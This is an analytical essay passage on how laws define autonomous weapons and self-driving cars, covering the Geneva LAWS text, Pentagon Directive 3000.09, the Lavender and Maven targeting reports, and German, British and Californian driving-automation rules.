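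Under paragraph 25, the missile's status depends on how the crew uses it. It falls outside the description if they pick out a particular tank, but inside if they fire it into a valley where they expect tanks and its sensor selects one, because they have then specified only a class of target. This is difficult to reconcile with the Chair's statement that only capability matters, since the missile has the same capabilities both times. The opening of paragraph 25 is a capability test, but the exclusion in sub-paragraph A depends on what people did before a particular attack, so an official could not determine whether the missile was a LAWS by examining it in a warehouse.

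A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If its user has set it to attack a certain model of armoured vehicle, it is autonomous under the directive and a LAWS under paragraph 25, because a model is not a specific target group. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

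The easiest way to change the munition's status is to have an operator approve each vehicle before the drone dives. The munition would then be semi-autonomous under the directive, as long as nobody planned to use it without the operator. It would probably also fall outside paragraph 25's description for that attack, because a person carrying out the attack had determined the specific target. Neither definition specifies how long the operator must look at the screen or what it must show, so tapping "approve" on every target the software proposes might be enough under both.

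Outsiders may also be unable to find out what the operator did, because a drone that has exploded leaves little evidence of who selected its target. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone being used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. Russia deployed another drone, the V2U, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

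The ship's gun is a different case because there may be only seconds to stop a missile. In automatic mode, the gun detects incoming objects, picks out the dangerous ones and shoots at them, while a sailor watches and can switch it off. The gun is plainly autonomous under the directive, since the sailor does not select the targets, but the exemption for defending crewed ships covers this kind of weapon. The Pentagon therefore asked for less scrutiny of that use while accepting that the gun was autonomous.

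Paragraph 25 has no such exemption in its description. The crew have set only the characteristics of a threat, such as its speed and direction, and this does not exclude the gun from the description. The gun normally shoots at missiles, but if it can also identify and shoot down a crewed aircraft, it is capable of killing. Its defensive purpose does not exclude it either, given the Chair's statement about primary function. Czechia had warned against a reading that would automatically include air defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. The resulting description seems broad enough to include many of these systems, and any special treatment would have to come from the duties attached to the description.

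Counting defensive guns as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is not necessarily a mistake, because being a LAWS does not make a weapon illegal. A broad definition with lighter duties for defensive guns is better than a narrow one that encourages navies to describe a supervising sailor as the person who selects the targets. But states will accept a broad definition only if they trust that the duties will be reasonable, and they have no binding agreement on what those duties are.

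### Where the weapon ends

Sari's main criticism of paragraph 25 is that it might cover far more than weapons. Modern armies connect many sensors, computers and launchers in a network. Data from one radar may pass through an analysis program to whichever launcher is closest, and a different radar may supply the data an hour later. If every component that can contribute to an attack belongs to the weapon system, the system has no fixed boundary, and nobody can list its parts in advance.

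The older phrase, "functionally integrated", would have limited this. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the older phrase the station was not part of the weapon. The new phrase is looser and could cover the station, because it and the battery do operate together. Sari suggests that states might therefore have to treat ordinary sensors as parts of a weapon and check their legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a review of new weapons. He does not think this is necessarily a flaw, but he doubts the group intended it.

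The record suggests it did not intend anything so broad. In den Bosch said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, and Australia understood the draft then under discussion as not covering decision-support systems that merely supply information to a LAWS. The case for including a weather station is weak even on a literal reading, because it does not identify, select or engage anything. Sari's objection has more force for a radar that helps to identify targets.

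A narrow boundary would create a worse problem. Suppose an unarmed drone selects targets and sends their coordinates to a separate missile, which flies to them. Neither would be a LAWS on its own, because the drone has no weapon and the missile does not select its target. SCHUFA and the banks had split their decisions in much the same way. Paragraph 25 treats the drone and missile as one system, whereas the American directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS argues that the United States should treat the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

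### The Review Conference

The expert group's report recommended that the treaty's members, at their Review Conference in November 2026, endorse the agreed elements, including paragraph 25, and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The group had deliberately left open what kind of instrument the elements might become.

Governments disagreed about this at a preparatory meeting in September, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes to the elements at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Britain and China each wanted a new mandate that built on the report, but didn't say what it should produce. Before the report was adopted,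 Turkey had declared that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

Turkey also put on record its understanding that the elements do not in themselves create new legal obligations. Unless states turn them into a binding instrument, a government can accept that its weapon fits the description in paragraph 25 without taking on any new duty. It therefore has little reason to dispute the description or to add an operator so that the weapon no longer fits it.

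## Does a commander's approval make it a human decision?

An army can stay outside both definitions without changing its weapons. Software searches phone records, drone video and intelligence files for possible targets, an officer approves each one, and the army attacks it with ordinary aircraft and bombs. The American directive does not apply to the software because it is not a weapon system, and the officer's approval of each specific target keeps the attack outside paragraph 25. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, but its own definition also excludes this arrangement because it describes them as weapons that select and engage targets "without further human intervention" (ICRC 2026).

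For systems that only propose targets, both definitions therefore mostly test whether a human is present. European regulators refused to count a token click as human involvement, but no regulator exists to apply the same rule to an officer who approves a target within seconds.

The law of war still applies to every strike, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. But the army avoids the senior review in Washington and the Geneva text's requirements for human control.

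### Lavender

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described such a system in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, notes that his figures are disputed.

According to Abraham's article, the Lavender system gave most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members to find people who resembled them, for instance by sharing a chat group with a militant or often changing phones. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and in the first weeks of the war the list reached as many as 37,000 people.

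The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. After that, the article says, officers no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. He used that time to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles and a woman on the list meant the software had made a mistake.

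This check could catch a phone that a militant had passed on to his wife, but not a policeman, a civil defence worker or a man who shared a militant's name, all three of which the article gives as examples of errors. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and nearly all the men among them would have passed the check. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about five working weeks.

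A mistake could harm more people than the one named. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) cites reports that the rules allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking target and that strikes often hit family homes.

The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and dismissed the reported figures as "baseless in fact". It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

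The accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish what a whole army did. But the army's answer is mostly about its directives, while the officers described what they did in practice, so both accounts could be partly true. Calling Lavender a database doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a database can produce a list of people to kill. In the Uber and Austrian job centre cases, higher courts asked what staff did in practice, but nobody with the power to demand the Israeli army's records has asked the same about its officers. The Cove concludes that the army's procedure was either inadequate for the pace of the war or too poorly documented to withstand independent review.

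### Iran in 2026

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the American military used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, on the first day of its 2026 campaign against Iran. They also report that a missile attack on a school near a military base killed 175 people, mostly young girls. They describe Claude's involvement in that attack as speculation.

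Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, argued in The Guardian that much more of the responsibility lay with the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to identify targets, and with the officials behind it. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and Baker says that Maven targeted it based on old information because "people failed to update a database". This is his own analysis, not an official finding.

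If Baker is right, a longer review might not have saved the school. An officer who checked the target against the same database would have found it confirmed. He would have needed a recent photograph or some other independent source to catch the error.

Campaigners claim that armed drones that can strike independently are already in use in a few conflicts. The reported use of Claude and Maven in Iran is not evidence for that, because a program can help choose targets while people decide on every strike.

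The distinction also matters in contracts. According to the Lieber Institute, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". A limit on fully autonomous weapons would not obviously have covered software that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

### Duties about the quality of control

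Governments can also regulate how people control a weapon, instead of relying on a definition to keep machines from deciding. Paragraph 36 of the Geneva text is meant to do this. In the version that delegations took into the final week of talks, as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises it, the paragraph contained four measures:

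- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations,
- limits on the operation, such as the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements,
- assurance that only a human can change the targets and the parameters of the mission, and
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

An earlier working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would also have confined these weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. It had a separate provision for states to reduce automation bias as much as possible. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected to the loss of the limit on targets. It wanted to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus, by contrast,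 may carry soldiers in the morning but be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

During the last week the Chair changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", after Israel argued that the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. Singapore objected to continuous control on the grounds that a person cannot meaningfully intervene in each decision of an air defence system when missiles are seconds away. The adopted text still requires control and human judgment, along with measures for exercising them.

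Before adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it does not read these references as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within mission parameters already authorised by a person, and that the text creates no new legal standard. The Red Cross also told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, only over its effects in a particular attack.

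States disagreed more seriously about whether the measures are compulsory. According to a United Nations transcript of the talks, the Red Cross called them a minimum that states cannot treat as optional, while Canada said they were not cumulative obligations. Russia later said that states should choose their own forms of control. Bangladesh feared that the wording on indirect control would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

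That fear seems justified, because the four measures do not specify how long a person must look at a target or what information they must have. Paragraph 36 also applies only to weapons described in paragraph 25, so the limits on time and area would cover a drone that searches for targets on its own for six hours but not an officer who approves dozens of software-generated names a day. The November Review Conference agreed only to two more years of talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

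The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is deliberately flexible. The right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the function. The Lieber Institute suggests that a defence against drones may need less human input at the time of use than a loitering munition in a city. In March 2026, when more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A flexible standard suits the variety of weapons but makes it hard to show that any particular review was inadequate.

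The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more concrete in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and stop them. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

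The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June by 18 votes to 9. Congress still had not settled the matter by 22 October, when *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged it to include safeguards in the bill. If the language becomes law, the Pentagon will not be able to drop the human judgment requirement simply by revising its directive.

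| Rule | Does it cover software that only proposes targets? | What it asks of the person who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 36 | No, if a person determines each specific target | Nothing in that case |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Senate committee's draft | Possibly, since its provisions also deal with military AI | The same, with means to intervene and records of target selection |
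| Law of war | Yes, because it applies to the strike | Everything feasible to verify the target |

### Is software different from a staff officer?

A general who approves an airstrike has rarely seen the target himself. He relies on analysts, radar operators and pilots, but the decision is still considered his. *Command Responsibility* (2021) builds on this to argue that human control should mean the control a commander needs to command responsibly. The United States adds that the law of war already requires human judgment in telling combatants from civilians, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. On this view, a commander who wrongly approves a target is at fault whether a subordinate or a computer proposed it.

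People without targeting software make terrible mistakes too. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps and databases. A broad definition also creates the problem that Californian businesses raised about spreadsheets, because one that covers everything that helps an army find a target would cover maps, radios and binoculars.

But the comparison with staff only goes so far. A commander can ask an analyst how she knows that a man is a militant, and she may face discipline if she made it up. Her working hours also limit how many targets she can propose. Software removes that limit without giving the approving officers more time to review the targets. For this reason, the Lieber Institute thinks a flexible standard can quickly turn into nominal oversight, and it suggests minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

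Existing law may be stricter than its defenders suggest. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status and identifying the actual person or object. An officer who checks only that a target is male has done almost none of this. If the Lavender account is accurate, the practice it describes was probably already unlawful without any new definition. However, the commander can be held responsible only if somebody finds out that the approval involved no real check.

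The case for regulating target-proposing systems therefore seems stronger than the case for calling them autonomous weapons. States could require independent verification of every target, whether a person or a program proposed it, without regulating maps and binoculars. The Cove offers a version of this for a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and gives the legal officer 30 of them. The legal officer would first ask whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". A unit with no such evidence would have to say so before it fired.

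### The evidence armies keep secret

An army could test whether its officers' approvals are nominal. In an exercise, it could give one group of officers proposals from software and another group proposals from human analysts, at the same pace and with the same number of false targets planted among them. If both groups caught about the same number, that would support the view that software is another member of staff. If the first group approved many more false targets, the officers' approval would be a poor reason to exempt the software from the rules.

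Records of real reviews would also help, as they would at a lender or an insurer, especially if they could be compared with what the army later learned about the people it had killed. Knowing how often commanders have faced consequences for approving bad proposals would help show whether responsibility under the law of war is enough.

Armies hold nearly all of this information and have some good reasons not to publish it. For example, militants who knew which habits raised their scores would change those habits. That reason does not apply to a log of how many seconds an officer spent on each name, which an inspector with a security clearance could read in private. But such a log could be evidence of a war crime, so an army has another motive to keep it secret. Uber's drivers could make the company explain itself in court, but the family of someone killed in an airstrike usually has no comparable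 way to question an army.

The Senate committee's draft would at least preserve some of the evidence, although the Pentagon would hold it. Records of the software's data and logic would help explain why it proposed a school as a target. To find out whether anyone had checked, an investigator would also need to know what the officer opened and how long he looked at it.

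## When is the car, and not the person, the driver?

Traffic law has always needed to identify a driver, because the driver gets the fine and, in serious cases, goes to prison. Suppose a woman is reading her email on a motorway, in a car that is steering and braking by itself, when it hits a van stopped in her lane. She was obviously at fault if she was driving, but if she wasn't, somebody else may be responsible for the crash, even though she was the only person in the car.

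Most lawmakers who have dealt with this problem have either used or deliberately avoided SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE International, a professional association of engineers, publishes the standard.

### Four questions, six levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, signalling, and watching for and responding to hazards. Choosing the destination is not part of it, so a passenger who tells a robotaxi where to go is not driving.

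A system's level of automation depends on who or what steers and controls the speed, watches the road, and takes over when something fails. It also depends on whether the system works only under certain conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
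| 1 | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is level 1. If the car also keeps itself in the middle of its lane, that is level 2. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards a level because it acts only for a moment.

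A typical level 3 system drives in motorway traffic jams. The person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road, but must be ready to take over when the system signals, and must notice obvious faults such as broken suspension. At level 4, the system must handle its own failures, such as by parking on the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights, so the person can sleep. Level 5 is the same without the limits on roads and weather.

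A car on the motorway might behave in exactly the same way at levels 2 and 3, but the person in the driver's seat has different duties. At level 2 she should be watching the road, so reading her email is negligent. At level 3 the system's designers meant her to be able to read it, so punishing her would be unfair. Most of the legal consequences therefore start between those two levels. SAE International notes that some American states have defined "autonomous" vehicles as starting at roughly level 3.

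### The manufacturer assigns the level

A feature's level describes what the manufacturer designed it to do and doesn't measure how well it drives. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. A level 5 system is still level 5 when it meets a road it can't handle, and having a test driver supervise a level 4 prototype doesn't make it level 2. The point about supervision mattered in Uber's 2016 dispute with California over permits.

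The level of automation also determines the person's role, regardless of what the person is doing. A driver who stops watching the road at level 1 is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep at level 3 still counts as ready to take over, even though they aren't.

European data protection regulators would not count the empty clicks of the lender's employee as human involvement, but under the logic of J3016 he would remain the decision-maker because the lender's procedure gave him that role. That logic is sensible in a document meant to describe products, but in a law it would let the manufacturer determine who is responsible by choosing what to expect of its customers.

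Levels also apply to individual features rather than to whole cars. One car could have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 system for traffic jams and a level 4 parking system. To find out who was driving at the time of a crash, an investigator needs to know which of these features was on.

The 2021 edition mainly clarified the difference between levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). SAE has not published a newer edition. ISO/SAE PAS 22736, the technically equivalent international version, was still current in September 2026, though under review. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a joint revision that began in August 2023.

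### Germany: a driver who may look away

Germany amended its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, in 2017 to allow what SAE International calls level 3 automation. Drivers may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must do so when the system signals them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

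Reading email is therefore legal in principle. But the woman would have broken the law if the car had prompted her to take over and she had finished her message first, or if it had been weaving across the lane markings for a minute and she had ignored it.

The act also states that whoever activates such a system and uses it to control the car is a driver, even while not steering. So at level 3, Germany still treats the human, not the car, as the driver, but requires less of her.

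The German consumer federation vzbv criticised the bill in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) for not defining when a request to take over is timely. The act requires only a "sufficient" reserve of time and gives no number, so a court may have to decide whether the person behind the wheel responded too slowly or the car issued the request too late.

The names are also confusing, because German law calls these level 3 systems "highly or fully automated", although "full" automation is level 5 in J3016. The German parliament's research service reports in *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) that a government bill introduced in early 2026 proposed replacing the phrase with "automated driving".

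### Approving a manoeuvre without driving

In 2021 Germany added rules for level 4, covering vehicles that can drive "without a person driving the vehicle" in a defined operating area (Library of Congress translation, 2021). An authority must approve each area, and the car must be able to drive there without anyone constantly monitoring it.

The act still requires a person, called the technical supervisor, who can switch the system off and approve certain manoeuvres. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The car has to stop somewhere safe, propose a way to continue, and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. The supervisor should approve it only if the data are sufficient to judge it and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre chosen by the supervisor if it would put people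 at risk.

The supervisor approves what a machine proposes, much as the lender's employee does, but this approval doesn't turn the trip into human driving. The rules for autonomous vehicles still apply, and they give the supervisor separate duties. A company therefore can't avoid the level 4 rules by having someone in a control room approve the machine's proposals.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the owner or operating company, must record when the supervisor approved manoeuvres and store data on interventions and accidents. After a crash, an injured person can demand the data needed for a claim. Few people who are refused a loan could find out as much about the employee who confirmed the refusal. The vehicle's records would show if the supervisor approved forty manoeuvres in a minute, though not whether he thought about them.

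### Who pays in Germany

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries the vehicle causes even if the keeper is not at fault, whether a person or a system was driving. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the 2017 amendment doubled the maximum liability for highly and fully automated driving, to 10 million euros for personal injury. The driver's own liability depends on fault.

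If the man in the van is hurt, he can claim from the car's keeper and its insurer at level 2, 3 or 4. He doesn't have to prove which level was active or whether the woman was reading. The level affects whether she is personally at fault and whether the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Bundestag's research service considers how to divide responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the biggest remaining liability problem for bringing these cars to market.

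A person hit by a car in Germany still has somebody to claim compensation from even if the car counts as human-driven, which is an advantage over the rules on automated decisions.

### Ten seconds under the UN rules

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets technical conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, an early kind of level 3 automation. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

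The car has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. If she doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must start bringing itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though a severe failure can shorten this wait. The car also has to record when the automated system was on and when it issued such a request.

In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. Ten seconds is plenty of time for a person to look up from a phone, but perhaps not enough to understand why the car is returning control.

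The regulation fills part of the gap that the consumer federation had complained about, because it gives a number for when the car must begin stopping. National law, not the regulation, determines who pays for a crash, with the help of the car's records.

### Britain: no levels at all

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines self-driving without using the SAE levels. A vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if its makers designed or adapted it intending a feature to let it travel autonomously, and if it "is capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally".

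The law firm CMS's paper *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings. Only monitoring done with a view to intervening immediately counts. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* concludes that features which let drivers take their hands off the wheel but require them to watch the road should fail the test.

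This puts the British line in roughly the same place as the one between levels 2 and 3, but the British test also considers how well the car drives. A level 4 car that drives badly is still level 4, but it would not legally be self-driving in Britain. The government assesses safety against a set of principles, which it must frame so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024).

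Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and is named on a public register. A vehicle that can travel without anyone in charge on board also needs a licensed operator, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes.

The woman with the email would be a "user-in-charge" while the feature was on. She could not be prosecuted for how the car drove, though she would still have to wear a seat belt and be fit to take over. If the car signalled her to take over and gave her enough time, she would become responsible again when that time ran out. The car would still have to handle the situation safely if she did nothing.

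The company answers to a regulator rather than simply taking over the person's speeding tickets. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. For injuries, an earlier act of 2018 requires the insurer to pay first and lets it then claim against the manufacturer. The injured person therefore doesn't have to prove a defect in the software, which could take years and a team of experts.

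None of this has been tested at the intended scale. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full act in the second half of 2027.

### California: a ticket for the manufacturer

California requires manufacturers to get a permit before they test or deploy vehicles at levels 3 to 5 on public roads. A level 2 car needs no such permit, because the driver still monitors it.

California adopted a major revision of its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the new rules allow autonomous lorries of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, which the old rules prohibited. They also expand collision reporting and let the department restrict the size or speed of a company's fleet, or where and in what weather it operates. Previously, the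 department's strongest tool was to suspend or revoke a permit, a drastic response to smaller problems such as a fleet repeatedly blocking one junction.

A police officer who sees an empty car make an illegal turn has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

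Other parts of the revision also provide substitutes for things that people used to do. A human driver can see a firefighter waving traffic away. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the new rules require a manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area for as long as an emergency official specifies. The manufacturer must also tell emergency services how to move one of its vehicles off the road.

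California's vehicle code treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator of an autonomous vehicle or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. The state has not gone as far as Britain on compensation, and injured people mostly rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. After a robotaxi crash, it is fairly easy to identify a company to claim against, but a crash involving a privately owned level 3 car could lead to a long argument between the owner and the manufacturer.

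| Situation | Is the woman reading her email the driver? | Who answers for the car's driving |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 in any of these places | Yes, and she should be watching | She does, while in Germany the keeper is also liable without fault |
| Germany, level 3 | Yes, but she may look away until she has to take over | The keeper without fault, and she if she was at fault |
| Germany, level 4 in an approved area | No | The keeper without fault, while the supervisor and manufacturer have duties of their own |
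| Britain, authorised self-driving feature | Not for the way the car drives, until a handover | A named company to the regulator, and the insurer to the injured |
| California, level 3 | The vehicle code treats her as the operator | The manufacturer to the DMV, and whoever a court finds liable to the injured |

### Is level 3 a mistake?

Critics have long objected that level 3 relies on something people do badly. The person in the driver's seat is allowed to stop paying attention, but must then understand a traffic situation and take control of a fast car within seconds. Research on automation bias gives some reason for concern. J3016 requires a level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it signals the person to take over, which may be too short at motorway speed.

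A defender can answer that the system has to request a takeover in good time, and that many cars will stop themselves if nobody responds. But J3016 classes a stop in the middle of the lane as only a failure mitigation strategy, which doesn't make the car level 4. The stop may also leave the car standing on a motorway, like the van that the woman hit.

There is little road experience to settle the argument. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained German approval for level 3 systems in production cars, but announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them. The Bundestag's research service attributes this to high costs and low demand. That is evidence that customers didn't think permission to look away was worth the price, but not that they were bad at taking over from the system.

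A car that can always deal safely with a person who doesn't respond to a request to take over hardly needs that person, and the manufacturer could take responsibility for the whole trip. If the car can't do this, the law relies on her to react quickly enough to keep the trip safe. Britain's approach seems better than Germany's here, because it requires the car to cope with a failed handover and holds a company responsible for the driving until she should have taken over.

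### A ladder or a vocabulary?

SAE International describes its levels, numbered 0 to 5, as names for different ways of dividing the work of driving between person and car. Although the numbers look like a scale of progress, SAE says they don't rank systems by merit or technical sophistication. It also rules out fractions such as "level 2.5".

A higher level of driving automation isn't always harder to build. Driverless airport shuttles on closed tracks have been level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car that can drive on an open road in the rain is much harder to build. However, under the same conditions, a level 4 system does everything a level 3 system does and also handles its own failures. Names like "partial", "high" and "full" automation also make it understandable that people read the levels as a ranking.

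Hybrid forms of automation are also hard to fit into the levels, as *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* discusses. A robotaxi with no driver inside sounds like level 4, but it is level 3 if it sometimes relies on a person in an office to take over after a failure. If that person only gives it advice, it can still be level 4, though a passenger couldn't tell the difference.

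SAE International's main defence is that J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements. Calling a feature level 3 doesn't mean it is safe or unsafe. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a level as a safety rating, but it is less convincing against complaints about how laws use the levels, because one of the standard's stated purposes is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations.

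The levels are a flawed trigger definition because the manufacturer assigns them and nobody can check them conclusively by testing the car. Britain reduces this problem by having the government assess what a vehicle can do. But its test also requires that the car be intended to drive itself, so if a company designs a feature for use only under a driver's supervision, the customer remains the driver however well the car drives.

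## Can a company stay outside self-driving rules by keeping a supervising driver?

California requires no permit for a level 2 car, so a company can try to stay outside the permit rules by pointing to the person in the driver's seat. Uber tried this in 2016 and gave up within days. Tesla has made a similar argument since at least 2020, with much more success.

### Uber in San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber started a pilot of self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit California requires for testing autonomous vehicles. Anthony Levandowski, an Uber executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. The state's rules covered cars that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". He said that Uber's cars could not do that and that trained operators monitored them at all times.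 He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which needed no permit.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replied that twenty manufacturers had already obtained permits and that "Uber shall do the same", according to Auto Rental News. It then revoked the cars' registrations, saying it had issued them improperly because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles. Uber stopped the pilot after about a week (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*). By March 2017 the company was saying it would apply for the permit (Fortune, 2017).

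Uber's interpretation would have made the testing permit nearly useless. Companies test self-driving cars because the cars can't yet drive reliably on their own. If cars that needed a monitor were exempt from the rules, a company would need the permit only once it had little left to test.

The comparison with Tesla is harder to dismiss. Levandowski said that Uber had asked the DMV what was different about its technology and got no answer. The best answer is probably that Uber was developing a car to drive without anyone at the wheel, while Tesla was selling a feature for drivers to supervise. But that distinction depends on the companies' plans, so two cars that drive identically could be classified differently. Uber gave in without getting a court to rule on the question.

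### Tesla's letters to California

Tesla sells an optional software package called Full Self-Driving (FSD). In 2020 it began piloting a feature called City Streets, which extended the system from motorways to ordinary roads. The DMV asked what the feature could do, and Tesla answered in a series of letters.

In its letter of November 2020, quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla maintained that City Streets kept the car at level 2 and did not make it autonomous under the DMV's definition. It listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and debris on the road. In December it added that even the finished version "will continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature", according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021).

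That last point made Tesla's argument stronger than Uber's, because under J3016 a prototype of a driverless car already counts as driverless, while a prototype of a level 2 feature is only level 2.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was meanwhile telling the public to expect level 5 by the end of 2021. DMV officials asked Tesla about this on a call in March 2021, and California DMV (2021) includes their notes. CJ Moore, a Tesla engineer, said Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". Moore said Tesla could not move to a higher level until drivers needed to intervene only about once every one or two million miles. Tesla's representatives added that they would know well before a release if the software was approaching level 3 performance.

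The DMV's follow-up letter recorded Tesla's commitment to seek a permit if it developed features at level 3 or above. The state was relying on Tesla to notice when its product no longer qualified for the exemption and to report this, even though reporting it would bring new duties.

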